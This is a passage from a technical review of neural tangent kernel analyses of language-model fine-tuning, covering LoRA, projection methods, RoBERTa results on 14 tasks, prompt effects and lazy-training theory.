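On TREC at 16-shot, the symmetric sign kernel scored 58.1% and the asymmetric one 22.7%, although theory favours the asymmetric kernel. An appendix table in the same paper gives 20.7% for the asymmetric fit. Both asymmetric scores are below the 27.4% that the pretrained model scored without any fitting. At 64-shot, the symmetric kernel rose to 82.0%, while the asymmetric one still scored only 21.0%.

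Both kernels come from the same gradients, so missing gradient features can't explain the difference. The asymmetric kernel also worked on the same questions when Malladi and colleagues replaced the prompt with a new classification layer, scoring 64.6% at 16-shot compared with the symmetric kernel's 63.5%. It did well on a prompted news task with four classes too, so having several classes isn't enough to make it fail. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the non-standard solver is responsible, but they don't isolate the cause.

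Fine-tuning with Adam reached 79.6%, so the kernel gap is 21.5 points with the symmetric kernel and 56.9 with the asymmetric one. A forecaster who computed only the asymmetric fit would have greatly overestimated what fine-tuning adds beyond the pretrained gradient features. Comparing each fit with the untrained model's score or fitting a second kernel would have exposed the problem. Including "no correction" among the settings compared on the validation set would also help.

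### Why LoRA roughly preserves the kernel

Many engineers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix W, adds the product BA of two thin matrices to it, and trains B and A. The product has rank at most r, and Malladi and colleagues set r to 8.

Consider one layer with input v and output h = Wv + BAv, where B starts at zero and A starts with random entries. Let d be the derivative of the model's output with respect to h. In full fine-tuning, the gradient for W consists of all products of an entry of d with an entry of v. For two inputs, the layer therefore contributes

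(d · d′)(v · v′)

to the kernel. With LoRA, the gradient for A is zero because B is zero, and the gradient for B consists of products of entries of d and Av. The contribution becomes

(d · d′)(Av · Av′).

The only difference is that A compresses v to r numbers. If B is random and A is zero, the same argument applies with d compressed instead of v.

By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a suitably scaled random projection roughly preserves inner products. Suppose the squared lengths of d and v never exceed c. Malladi and colleagues prove that, for N inputs, the probability that any entry of the layer's kernel changes by c²ε or more is at most

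4N² exp(−(ε² − ε³)r/4).

This bound is too loose to be useful at the ranks people use. With 32 inputs and ε = 0.5, it falls below 5% only when r exceeds about 360, nearly half the width of RoBERTa-base. At r = 8 it is far above 1 for every ε, so it gives no guarantee.

The experiments are more encouraging. At 16-shot, the rank-8 LoRA kernel scored within one point of the full kernel on five of six tasks. On the sixth, RTE, it scored 3.8 points lower, but scores on that task varied by about 5 points between training samples. One likely reason is that each layer has its own random matrix, so the errors partly cancel when the layers' contributions are added to form the kernel. A preserved kernel explains why LoRA works as well as full fine-tuning, but only if full fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour.

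### Memory, random projection and subsampling

The gradients take up far more memory than the kernel matrix computed from them. At 32-bit precision each number takes four bytes, so one gradient of a 125-million-parameter model takes 0.5 GB and 32 of them take 16 GB. A single gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 28 GB. For TREC at 64-shot, the smaller model's 2,304 gradients would take 1.15 TB, while the kernel matrix takes 21 MB.

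Backward passes also need memory for the activations inside the network. Kowsher and Chen (2026) report in *Where You Backpropagate Matters* that these activations take more than 100 GB when an 8-billion-parameter model is fine-tuned on sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words).

A program can save memory without any approximation by working through the model one layer at a time, adding each layer's inner products to the kernel and then discarding that layer's gradients. Jacobian-vector products also avoid storing all the gradients, but they need a forward pass for every combination of a kernel row and an input. For TREC at 64-shot with 500 test questions, that is about two million passes. Jacobian-vector products can't compute the symmetric sign kernel, which needs the signs of both gradients. Malladi and colleagues report that this kernel took substantially more memory and time.

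Random projection is the main approximation. It multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix to shorten it to r numbers, and the program stores only those numbers. The probability bound for LoRA applies here too, where c is now the largest squared length of a gradient and the error is at most cε. For 2,304 gradients, an r of about 8,800 keeps every kernel entry within 0.1c with 95% probability and reduces storage from 1.15 TB to about 81 MB. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the model, so a 7-billion-parameter model would need no more storage.

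The random matrix would have more than a trillion entries, so software has to generate it piece by piece. The open-source library TRAK, written to trace a model's predictions back to its training examples, does this on a graphics processor.

Projection can lose information a task needs. The error bound is relative to the longest gradient, so the error can be large compared with a small kernel entry. If all the gradients share a large common part, the differences that separate the classes may be smaller than the error. A weak penalty makes this worse, because the regression then magnifies directions with small eigenvalues. The projected kernel also has rank at most r, so if r is below CN, the regression can't fit every possible set of labels. Any of these losses could be mistaken for a real kernel gap. Repeating the fit with a new random matrix and a larger r is a simple way to check for them.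 For the sign kernels, the program must take the signs before projecting, since projection mixes the parameters.

Subsampling parameters is simpler. A program can compute the inner product over a random 1% of the parameters and multiply by 100. This estimate is right on average but unreliable when a few parameters dominate. If one parameter contributes half of a kernel entry, a 1% sample will usually miss it. Keeping only a few whole layers gives the exact kernel for fine-tuning those layers alone, which may behave differently from fine-tuning the full model.

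Computing the kernel from LoRA gradients also saves memory. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, the full gradient has 589,824 numbers, while the gradient for LoRA's B matrix at rank 8 has 6,144. If the planned fine-tuning uses LoRA, using these gradients involves no approximation, which is why Rahimi Afzal and colleagues compute their kernel on the LoRA parameters.

Using fewer test inputs makes the fit's score less precise but does not change the fit. Malladi and colleagues capped most of their test sets at 1,000 examples, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points when accuracy is 60%.

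### What to differentiate in a model that generates text

A text-generating model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary at every position. If the task has a fixed set of answers, the prompt can end just before the answer, and the next-token scores of the label words serve as the output. The rest of the procedure stays the same. Malladi and colleagues' theory covers such models, but they ran experiments only on a model that fills in blanks.

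The last position of the prompt is the natural place to read the scores, because each position in these models depends only on the text up to that point. Kowsher and Chen also favour late positions. They prove that, under a condition on the hidden activations, a later position can fit any training labels that an earlier one can, up to a small error. Their proof compares hidden activations, not gradients, so it supports the choice only indirectly.

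Free-form answers are harder because, with a vocabulary of 50,000, an answer of 100 tokens involves five million scores, each with its own gradient. Kowsher and Chen define a kernel for each position and add the kernels together, which keeps the matrix at N × N. But the sum leaves out how training at one position affects the output at another.

The log-probability of a reference answer is a single number, but its gradient is the negative gradient of the usual training loss, so it shrinks on examples the model already answers well. The difference in log-probability between two chosen replies avoids this problem. For one-token replies, it equals the difference between their raw scores. To study whether fine-tuning makes a model more willing to correct its users, for example, a researcher could compare a reply that corrects a false statement with one that accepts it. The researcher would need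 to score both the kernel fit and the fine-tuned model on that difference, and the result would not cover other replies the model might generate.

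## Where the kernel matched fine-tuning and where it failed: 14 language tasks

Most evidence on how closely a kernel fit matches fine-tuning on language tasks comes from one study of one small model. Malladi and colleagues compared the two on 14 classification tasks with RoBERTa-base. The kernel fit came within two points of fine-tuning on six tasks but fell 8 to 15 points short on three others. They attribute the failures to unnatural prompts. Their results support this explanation for one of the three tasks but fit it less well for the other two.

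### The tasks and their prompts

For each task, Malladi and colleagues drew five random training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64, then averaged the test scores over the five sets of each size. They also ran part of the comparison on three sets with 512 examples per class.

Fine-tuning ran for 32 steps per training example, with eight checks on the validation set to pick the best stopping point. With batches of 2 to 8, a full run went through each example between 64 and 256 times, so training wasn't especially brief even though the training sets were small.

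The prompts for every task except AG News came from earlier work by Gao, Fisch and Chen, who did not write them with the kernel in mind. Their work did not include AG News. In the table below, a line marks the blank.

| Task | What the model decides | Added text | Label words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, MR | Whether a film-review sentence is positive or negative | "It was ___." after the text | great, terrible |
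| CR | The same for customer reviews | "It was ___." after the text | great, terrible |
| SST-5 | How positive a film-review sentence is, in five grades | "It was ___." after the text | great, good, okay, bad, terrible |
| MPQA | Whether a short phrase expresses a positive or negative opinion | "It was ___." after the text | great, terrible |
| Subj | Whether a sentence is subjective or objective | "This is ___." after the text | subjective, objective |
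| TREC | What type of answer a question asks for | "___:" before the question | Description, Expression, Entity, Human, Location, Number |
| AG News | The topic of a news article | "This article is about ___ news." after the text | world, sports, business, tech |
| MNLI, SNLI | Whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither | "? ___," between the sentences | Yes, Maybe, No |
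| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | "? ___," between the two | Yes, No |
| RTE | Whether the second sentence follows from the first | "? ___," between the sentences | Yes, No |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | "___," between the sentences | Yes, No |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | "___," between the questions | Yes, No |

MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and RTE are entailment tasks. In SNLI, for instance, the model might have to fill the blank in "A man plays guitar on a stage? ___, the man is famous." The right word is "Maybe", because the first sentence neither implies nor rules out the second.

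### Scores with 64 examples per class

The next table compares fine-tuning by SGD with a fit using the ordinary eNTK. The last column gives the share of fine-tuning's improvement over the pretrained model that the kernel fit reproduced. This share can't be calculated for MRPC and QQP because the trained models' scores are F1, which combines the rates of false alarms and missed cases, while the pretrained model's scores are accuracy.

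| Task | Before training | Fine-tuned | Kernel fit | Kernel gap | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 95% |
| SST-5 | 32.6 | 45.8 | 46.0 | −0.2 | 102% |
| MR | 71.9 | 85.6 | 86.4 | −0.8 | 106% |
| CR | 86.2 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 0.6 | 93% |
| MPQA | 68.2 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 3.6 | 78% |
| Subj | 54.6 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 1.5 | 96% |
| TREC | 27.4 | 93.2 | 77.8 | 15.4 | 77% |
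| AG News | 68.7 | 86.8 | 85.6 | 1.2 | 93% |
| MNLI | 48.1 | 68.7 | 60.4 | 8.3 | 60% |
| SNLI | 49.8 | 77.3 | 65.5 | 11.8 | 57% |
| QNLI | 51.2 | 72.8 | 67.3 | 5.5 | 75% |
| RTE | 53.1 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 2.4 | 85% |
| MRPC | – | 82.8 | 79.2 | 3.6 | – |
| QQP | – | 69.2 | 66.4 | 2.8 | – |

The six tasks with gaps below two points all involve classifying the tone or topic of a single text. Kernel regression scored slightly higher than fine-tuning on MR and SST-5. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the regression can give less weight to odd training examples, while noisy gradients harm fine-tuning more.

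Every task that compares two texts has a gap of at least 2.4 points. Some of these gaps are hard to tell from noise. On RTE, both methods' scores varied by 2.5 points between training samples, about as much as the gap.

The kernel's failures rank differently by raw gap to fine-tuning than by the share of fine-tuning's gain that the kernel reproduced. TREC has the largest gap, but fine-tuning also gained the most there, 66 points, and the kernel reproduced about three quarters of that gain. On SNLI and MNLI, it reproduced less than two thirds. A forecast of feature learning based on poor kernel fit would therefore depend on the choice of measure.

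The same tasks had the largest gaps at 64-shot when fine-tuning used Adam instead of SGD. With the symmetric sign kernel, the gaps were 12.8 points on SNLI, 10.6 on TREC, 8.8 on QNLI and 7.1 on MNLI.

### Three cut-offs chosen by hand

Malladi and colleagues turned these measurements into verdicts by applying three criteria to each training sample:

1. The kernel "solves" the task if its score reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's score.
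2. Linearization holds if the first-order approximation, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, recovers at least 50% of the gain from fine-tuning.
3. The features count as fixed if the kernel distance is below 2.0.

A sample shows kernel behaviour if it meets all three criteria. The definition of kernel behaviour gives no numerical limits, so the researchers chose the limits "manually for ease of presentation" and urge readers to look at the scores themselves.

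The paper reports that the kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and that 8 of those showed kernel behaviour. TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA consistently did not show it, and AG News did not show it when trained with Adam.

The count of 12 looks slightly high. With SGD, the kernel met the 90% criterion in at least three of the five samples on 11 tasks, at both 16-shot and 64-shot. With Adam, it did so on 12 tasks at 16-shot and 11 at 64-shot. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the kernel came within 10% of fine-tuning at both sizes on 10 tasks.

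The count of 8 holds up better. With SGD at either size, and with Adam at 64-shot, exactly eight tasks met all three criteria in most samples, though not always the same eight. Few tasks met them in every sample; with SGD at 64-shot, only SST-2, MR and CR did so in all five.

The 90% criterion is easy to pass when the pretrained model is already good. On CR, the pretrained model scored 86.2, which is 91% of the fine-tuned score, so a kernel fit with no improvement over the pretrained model would still have "solved" the task. On 16-shot RTE, the pretrained model scored 53.1, just below the threshold of 54.0 set by the fine-tuned score of 60.0.

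The share of the gain avoids this problem because it counts only what training added. Of the 12 tasks where it can be calculated, the five with the lowest shares are the five that Malladi and colleagues list as lacking kernel behaviour. The gap between the two groups is small. MPQA has the highest share of the five at 78%, and RTE has the lowest of the rest at 85%, so another five training samples might well have reversed their order.

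Linearization also held less consistently than the text of the paper suggests. Malladi and colleagues write that it holds for all the tasks the kernel can solve. But at 64-shot with SGD, the kernel solved MPQA and MRPC in all five samples, while the linearized model recovered half of the gain in only two of the five on each task. On these tasks, the linear approximation often described fine-tuning poorly even though the kernel performed well.

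TREC is the most extreme case. With Adam at 64-shot, the linearized model raised the score from 27.4 to only 31.2, while the fine-tuned model reached 92.6. Regression with the symmetric sign kernel reached 82.0. Regression on the pretrained gradient features could therefore achieve most of the improvement, even though the linear approximation did not capture the effect of fine-tuning's weight changes.

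The cut-off on kernel distance rarely decided anything. With SGD at 64-shot, TREC was the only task that failed it in most samples.

### How much of the match comes from the prompt

Malladi and colleagues repeated the comparison using standard fine-tuning, in which a new classification layer replaces the prompt. At 64-shot, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning widened on 10 of the 14 tasks, growing from 0.5 to 7.9 points on SST-2 and from 0.6 to 10.1 on CR. They conclude that a prompt is critical for the kernel to match fine-tuning.

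The paper's most striking example, QQP, is less reliable. The gap between the kernel and fine-tuning grew from 2.8 points with a prompt to 16.4 without one, but the kernel's scores without a prompt averaged 48.4 and varied by 19.3 points between samples. Both sign kernels scored above 61 in the same setting. One or two failed fits could account for much of the 16.4-point gap.

Without a prompt, the kernel can also score close to fine-tuning because neither method learned much. On 16-shot MNLI, fine-tuning scored 35.2 and the kernel 34.9, while guessing gives about 33.

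Replacing the prompt with a new layer removes the added words and also stops using the model's existing word predictions. *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters* (Logan, Balažević and colleagues, 2021) introduced the "null prompt", which makes only the first change. It consists of just the input and a blank. For a film review, the model still chooses between "great" and "terrible", but the prompt no longer includes "It was".

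Malladi and colleagues tried null prompts on six tasks in the 16-shot setting. They also tried prompts and label words that Gao, Fisch and Chen had found by automatic search on a larger version of RoBERTa. Each cell below gives the score from fine-tuning with SGD, then the score from the kernel fit.

| Task | New layer, no prompt | Null prompt | Hand-written prompt | Prompt found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
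| SST-2 | 79.7 / 62.3 | 88.1 / 78.3 | 89.0 / 88.3 | 89.2 / 88.6 |
| MR | 64.8 / 61.2 | 82.8 / 78.7 | 83.2 / 84.7 | 80.1 / 78.5 |
| CR | 86.6 / 67.5 | 93.4 / 91.7 | 93.3 / 93.2 | 93.2 / 93.5 |
| QNLI | 52.5 / 50.3 | 59.0 / 55.8 | 62.1 / 60.1 | 58.7 / 56.7 |
| RTE | 50.2 / 48.7 | 54.1 / 55.5 | 60.0 / 60.0 | 61.6 / 57.4 |
| QQP | 55.3 / 50.8 | 57.6 / 57.4 | 62.1 / 58.2 | 59.0 / 60.2 |

Removing "It was" from the prompt lowered the kernel's score on SST-2 from 88.3 to 78.3, while fine-tuning's score only dropped from 89.0 to 88.1. The training examples were still the same kind of film reviews with the same labels, but the gap between the two methods grew to almost 10 points. The gap therefore depends on both the task and the prompt, so two people who wrote different prompts for the same data could make different forecasts.

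The effect was much weaker on the other tasks. With the null prompt, the gap was 4.1 points on MR and 1.7 on CR, and on RTE the kernel scored higher than fine-tuning. Of the six tasks, only SST-2 averaged below the 90% cut-off.

On the sentiment tasks, most of the prompt's benefit to the kernel came from reusing the model's word predictions. On SST-2, the kernel scored 62.3 with a new layer, 78.3 with the null prompt and 88.3 with the full prompt. On CR, its score rose from 67.5 with a new layer to 91.7 with the null prompt, and adding "It was" raised it by only another 1.5 points.

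Logan and colleagues found something similar for fine-tuning. They combined null prompts with randomly chosen label words, so that no part of the prompt carried meaning. Fine-tuning with these prompts still beat standard fine-tuning significantly on three tasks with RoBERTa-large and five with ALBERT, another model that fills in blanks. They credit some of the success of prompt-based fine-tuning to the basic set-up of predicting a word in a blank.

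Fine-tuning sometimes depends more on the prompt than it did on SST-2 in the table above. When Logan and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of RoBERTa-large on SST-2, accuracy fell from 92.6 with a hand-written prompt to 83.8 with a null prompt. An equal drop on RoBERTa-base would have nearly closed the gap between fine-tuning and the kernel without any improvement in the kernel's score.

### Do unnatural prompts explain the failures?

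Malladi and colleagues argue that kernel behaviour requires a prompt that makes the task resemble pretraining. Filling the blank correctly should then be something the pretrained model can nearly do already, so that fine-tuning has little left to change. They back this with a theorem about very wide networks and suggest what is wrong with each of the five prompts:

- The TREC prompt is only a blank and a colon, which gives the model too little indication of the task.
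- In MNLI and SNLI, joining the two sentences with "Maybe" produces ungrammatical text.
- In QNLI, the first text is often a question that has no yes-or-no answer, so "Yes" and "No" are odd words to put after it.
- In MPQA, "It was" follows phrases of one or two words, although it suits complete sentences better.

These explanations came after the results, and Malladi and colleagues did not measure how natural each prompt was. Someone judging the prompts in advance might have called different ones unnatural. The QQP prompt joins two questions with "Yes" or "No", as in "How do I learn to cook? Yes, what is the best way to learn cooking?" That seems at least as odd as the QNLI prompt, but the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning on QQP was only 2.8 points.

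The TREC scores without a prompt support the explanation that the prompt harms the kernel. At 64-shot, removing the prompt raised the kernel's score from 77.8 to 81.9 and shrank its gap to fine-tuning from 15.4 points to 4.9. The gap shrank partly because fine-tuning got worse without the prompt. But at 512-shot, fine-tuning scored 97.2 either way, while the kernel scored 88.2 with the prompt and 93.3 without it. Malladi and colleagues do not discuss this result, and write that kernels computed with a prompt consistently outperform those without one.

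MNLI and SNLI look different, because the prompt helped the kernel substantially on both. At 64-shot, it raised the kernel's score from 50.1 to 65.5 on SNLI and from 42.6 to 60.4 on MNLI. The gap between the kernel and fine-tuning on SNLI stayed at 11.8 points only because fine-tuning improved by the same amount. At 512-shot on MNLI, fine-tuning scored about 78 with or without the prompt, and the prompt cut the gap from 20.2 points to 11.0. The prompts may still be imperfect, but bad wording is a less convincing explanation for the remaining gaps.

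The experiments with different prompts can't settle whether poor prompts explain the kernel's failures, because they cover only one of the five failing tasks, QNLI. With the prompt found by automatic search, fine-tuning and the kernel both scored 3.4 points lower on QNLI, so the gap stayed at 2.0 points. This is a weak test because the 16-shot gap was already small. The SST-2 result shows that a worse prompt can create a gap where there was none. For prompts to explain the failures, a better prompt would also have to close the gap on TREC, MNLI or SNLI, and Malladi and colleagues report no experiment on that.

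The paper says the entailment results point to "a deeper mystery". The kernel failed on MNLI and SNLI, where RoBERTa-base scored 48.1 and 49.8 before fine-tuning, well above the 33 expected from guessing. It solved QNLI and RTE, where the model scored 51.2 and 53.1, barely above the 50 expected from guessing. If a model that starts out good at a task needs to change less, the kernel should instead do best where the pretrained model does best.

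Part of this contrast comes from the lenient 90% criterion, but the kernel still reproduced more of the gain on QNLI (75%) and RTE (85%) than on MNLI (60%) and SNLI (57%). The contrast also extends beyond entailment, since the pretrained model was close to guessing on Subj too, and there the kernel reproduced 96% of the gain.

The prompts for RTE and MNLI are identical except for the word "Maybe", so the difference between their results could come from that word or from the tasks themselves. Removing the neutral examples from MNLI would make "Maybe" unnecessary. If the kernel still fell well short of fine-tuning on the remaining examples, the wording could not be the main cause.

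## When theory expects fine-tuning to stay close to the kernel

Malladi and colleagues' theorem formalizes the idea that fine-tuning barely moves the weights if the pretrained model already performs a task almost perfectly. The theorem's premise is hard to check, and the one check they ran gives it little support. Other theories focus more on choices made before fine-tuning, such as the size of the classification layer and how pretraining scaled the network's layers.

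### From small errors to a fixed kernel

The theorem applies to a series of increasingly wide models, all pretrained the same way on the same data. A task is "natural" for this kind of pretraining if the output derivative χ approaches zero on every example as the width goes to infinity. The prompt is part of the task, so even with the same film reviews, changing the prompt can change whether the task is natural.

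For a natural task trained with SGD, the proof has three steps:

1. The gradient of the loss contains χ as a factor. A small χ therefore means a small update, which changes the output by an amount proportional to χ.
2. Because the output hardly changes, the errors can't grow much, so χ stays about as small in later steps as it was at the start.
3. Training with a small χ is equivalent to training with an ordinary χ and a smaller learning rate. Yang and Hu had already shown that wide networks enter the kernel regime if the learning rate shrinks with width any faster than stability requires.

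Malladi and colleagues illustrate this with a three-layer linear network in which two layers train. After one step, the change in the output has two terms. The first is proportional to χ and is exactly the kernel's prediction. The second is proportional to χ² and arises because both layers changed at once. When χ is around 0.01, the second term is roughly a hundredth of the first. During pretraining χ is not small, so the two terms are similar in size and the network learns features.

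The two-weight network f = abx from earlier behaves the same way. If the loss is half the squared error, χ starts at −0.21 for the label 1.21 and at −3 for the label 4. The corresponding kernel distances were 0.21 and 3.0.

In the three-layer example, extra width does not itself suppress the χ² part. It helps only under the assumption that wider models make smaller errors. Malladi and colleagues add that without this assumption, a model that learned features in pretraining will not show kernel behaviour in fine-tuning. If that holds for real models, a forecaster can expect the gradient features to change on an unnatural task.

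But the theorem describes an extreme case, a limit in which the pretrained model makes no errors and needs no fine-tuning. The formal definition divides the change in the output by the largest initial χ to keep the comparison meaningful. Real fine-tuning often makes large changes, as it did on Subj. The kernel still did well there, so it can evidently work in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

The definition also requires the model to give the right word all of the probability on every example, even a review whose tone is ambiguous. A well-calibrated model would not do that, however wide it is.

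### Where the assumptions fail

The argument fails at the start of fine-tuning if the classification layer is new and random. The layer's scores are then unrelated to the right answer, however good the pretrained model is. If the layer gives two classes equal scores, each class gets a probability of 0.5, and χ has size 0.5 on every example regardless of the pretrained model's width.

Pretraining in the kernel regime wouldn't help standard fine-tuning. Yang and Hu proved that if a model pretrained this way is given a newly initialized last layer, fine-tuning it in the infinite-width limit is the same as training from scratch.

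The theorem also assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows. The actual runs trained a network of width 768 on each example at least 64 times, so small changes could add up.

With Adam, the first step of the proof needs an extra assumption. Sign-based updates have the same size whether χ is large or small, so small errors don't ensure small updates. Malladi and colleagues assume that the learning rate is lowered in proportion to χ, and note that fine-tuning usually uses a lower rate than pretraining.

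AG News may be a case where this assumption failed. The kernel fit did well, but fine-tuning with Adam didn't show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate could have solved the task, but that they selected a larger one because it scored best. The choice of learning rate can therefore take a model out of the kernel regime even on a task the kernel could solve.

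### A check with two sizes of RoBERTa

If a task is natural, χ should fall as the model gets wider, and measuring χ requires no fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues compared RoBERTa-base (width 768) with RoBERTa-large (width 1,024). The table gives the average χ on nine two-class tasks and repeats the share of fine-tuning's gain that the kernel reproduced at 64-shot.

| Task | χ, base | χ, large | Share of the gain |
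|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.32 | 0.25 | 106% |
| MRPC | 0.56 | 0.52 | – |
| CR | 0.26 | 0.25 | 93% |
| RTE | 0.48 | 0.47 | 85% |
| SST-2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 95% |
| QNLI | 0.48 | 0.48 | 75% |
| MPQA | 0.38 | 0.40 | 78% |
| Subj | 0.43 | 0.46 | 96% |
| QQP | 0.49 | 0.52 | – |

χ fell clearly only on MR, and its average over the nine tasks went from 0.413 to 0.408. None of the values is close to zero, and several are near 0.5, the value a model would get if it always split its probability evenly between the two words.

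The check also doesn't separate the tasks on which the kernel did well from the others. The average χ rose on Subj, MPQA and QQP, so χ must have risen on at least some examples in each. These tasks therefore don't behave like natural tasks here, even though Subj is among the kernel's best results.

This is weak evidence against the theorem, because RoBERTa-large is also deeper than RoBERTa-base and the theorem is only about width. Malladi and colleagues call the test preliminary and say that public models with different widths and the same depth are hard to find. The two widths are also so close that χ would fall by only 13% if it were inversely proportional to the square root of width. The test also leaves out TREC, MNLI and SNLI, the three tasks with the largest kernel gaps.

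### Penalising distance from the pretrained weights

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues take a different route that doesn't rely on width. The penalty they add to the loss for moving away from the pretrained weights θ₀ is

(λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²,

and they bound how far fine-tuning with it can depart from linear training.

The bounds use four quantities. E is the size of the pretrained model's errors on the training set, and t is the training time. L limits how fast the outputs change with the weights, and L′ limits how fast the gradients change with the weights. With squared error and very small steps, the distance moved satisfies

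‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2LE(1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

This levels off at 2LE/λ. Without a penalty the limit is 2LEt, which keeps growing. The bound on the difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of the linear model is

2L²E(1 + 4L′E/λ)(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

Unlike the first bound, this one keeps growing with time even with a penalty. As the penalty becomes very strong, the bound approaches 2L²Et rather than zero. This is because the linear model in the proof trains without the penalty, so it keeps learning even when a very strong penalty holds the network still.

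As λ goes to zero, the second bound becomes 4L²L′E²t². Training has to correct errors of size E, so the departure from linearity, as a fraction of that correction, can be at most proportional to E. Malladi and colleagues also concluded that small initial errors favour the kernel, but this argument needs no assumption about width. It holds only while the weights stay in the region where L and L′ apply. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues themselves claim linearity only for penalised training.

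For short training runs, 4L²L′E²t² is smaller than 2L²Et, so the theory doesn't guarantee that adding a penalty brings the two models closer together. It is also unclear how tight the bounds are in practice. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues estimated how fast the output changes with the input, whereas L describes how fast it changes with the weights.

They tested the penalty by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with LoRA on SST-2 and on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. These runs used a version of Adam and a classification loss, whereas the theory assumes plain gradient descent and squared error. The method also switches the penalty off whenever pulling the weights back would raise the loss. In the table, "gap to linear" is the distance between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linear approximation.

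| Penalty λ | SST-2: distance moved | SST-2: gap to linear | SST-2: accuracy | CoLA: gap to linear | CoLA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 | 1.06 | 74.6 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 | 1.12 | 79.6 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5 | 1.39 | 80.4 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 2.96 | 92.4 | 1.25 | 79.4 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8 | 1.27 | 80.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0 | 1.32 | 80.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4 | 1.28 | 80.2 |
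| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 | 1.47 | 79.7 |

On CoLA, every penalty brought the model closer to linear, though larger penalties did not always bring it closer than smaller ones. On SST-2, only penalties of 5 or more did so. The unpenalised model moved much further from its pretrained weights than the model with λ = 0.1, but its outputs were closer to linear. The distance the weights move is therefore an unreliable guide to how linear the training was.

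Rahimi Afzal and colleagues say the results show that weaker penalties lead to larger departures from linearity, and don't discuss this exception. A second measure, the divergence between the two models' predicted probabilities, has the same reversal. Each figure comes from one point in training and is reported without a spread across runs, so the reversal might not recur.

### Training the classification layer first

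Engineers can avoid starting standard fine-tuning from random scores by first training the new layer alone, as Malladi and colleagues did. This first stage is called linear probing. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing Then Fine-Tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, used the kernel to study why the two-stage method often beats either stage by itself.

Suppose the output is v·φ(x), where φ(x) is the pretrained model's last hidden representation and v is the new layer. The kernel then has two parts:

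K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) + ⟨∇(v·φ(x)), ∇(v·φ(x′))⟩,

where the gradients in the second part are with respect to the weights of the pretrained model. The first part comes from training the new layer and doesn't depend on v. The second comes from training the model beneath it and grows with the square of v's length.

Tomihari and Sato found that linear probing makes v considerably longer, because the usual classification loss keeps falling as the scores grow. They conclude that a longer v reduces the changes to the pretrained features in the second stage. When v is twice as long, the representation has to move only half as far to produce the same change in the output. Probing also fits the training examples, which lowers χ before the rest of the model starts to train. However, probing makes the model's probabilities less well calibrated, although rescaling the scores afterwards can correct this.

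The network f = abx shows roughly how large the effect is if a represents the new layer. Starting from a = b = 1, raising the slope from 1 to 4 doubled b and increased the kernel by 300%. If training instead starts from a = 10 and b = 1 and raises the slope by the same amount, from 10 to 13, gradient descent with very small steps ends near a = 10.03 and b = 1.30, and the kernel grows by only 1.3%. The initial χ is −3 in both cases, so χ alone doesn't determine how much the kernel changes.

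Linear probing should therefore have helped the kernel match fine-tuning in Malladi and colleagues' standard runs, but the gap between the two was usually wider there than in runs with a prompt. Starting from an output layer trained by linear probing evidently didn't make up for losing the model's word predictions.

### How pretraining can set the regime

Two recent theories model pretraining and fine-tuning together and predict when fine-tuning will be lazy. In *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) study infinitely wide networks scaled so that they can still learn features. Each stage has its own "richness" setting, which divides the network's output before it enters the loss. When this setting is small, a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the labels. As the richness of fine-tuning goes to zero, fine-tuning becomes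 regression with the pretrained network's kernel.

In a linear network with plentiful pretraining data, pretraining strengthens the kernel along the direction the first task used. How much this helps depends on the direction the new task uses. Suppose only the output layer trains, on half as many new examples as there are input dimensions. Without pretraining, the test loss is 0.5, on a scale where always predicting zero gives 1. If pretraining triples the kernel's strength along the first task's direction, the loss falls to 0.125 when the new task uses the same direction and stays at 0.5 when it uses a perpendicular one.

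When pretraining is extremely rich, the hidden layer keeps only the first task's direction. Training the output layer alone then can't learn anything perpendicular to that direction, however many examples it gets. The full eNTK would do better despite the missing features, because it also includes the first layer's gradients, which still depend on every input direction. In the earlier network f = a(w·x), the hidden unit did not depend on x₂, yet the kernel fit learned x₂ perfectly.

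Lauditi and colleagues also pretrained nonlinear networks on 10,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, then trained them to distinguish two other classes using 200 images. Across their experiments, feature learning in the second stage helped when the new task had little data. A small training set alone may therefore not make the kernel a good substitute for fine-tuning.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analyse a network that amounts to many copies of f = abx side by side, one for each input feature. After pretraining, they reset the output weights to a chosen size g, as in standard fine-tuning. Whether a feature then trains lazily depends on the number

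s = 2c(1 + r)(1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)) + g².

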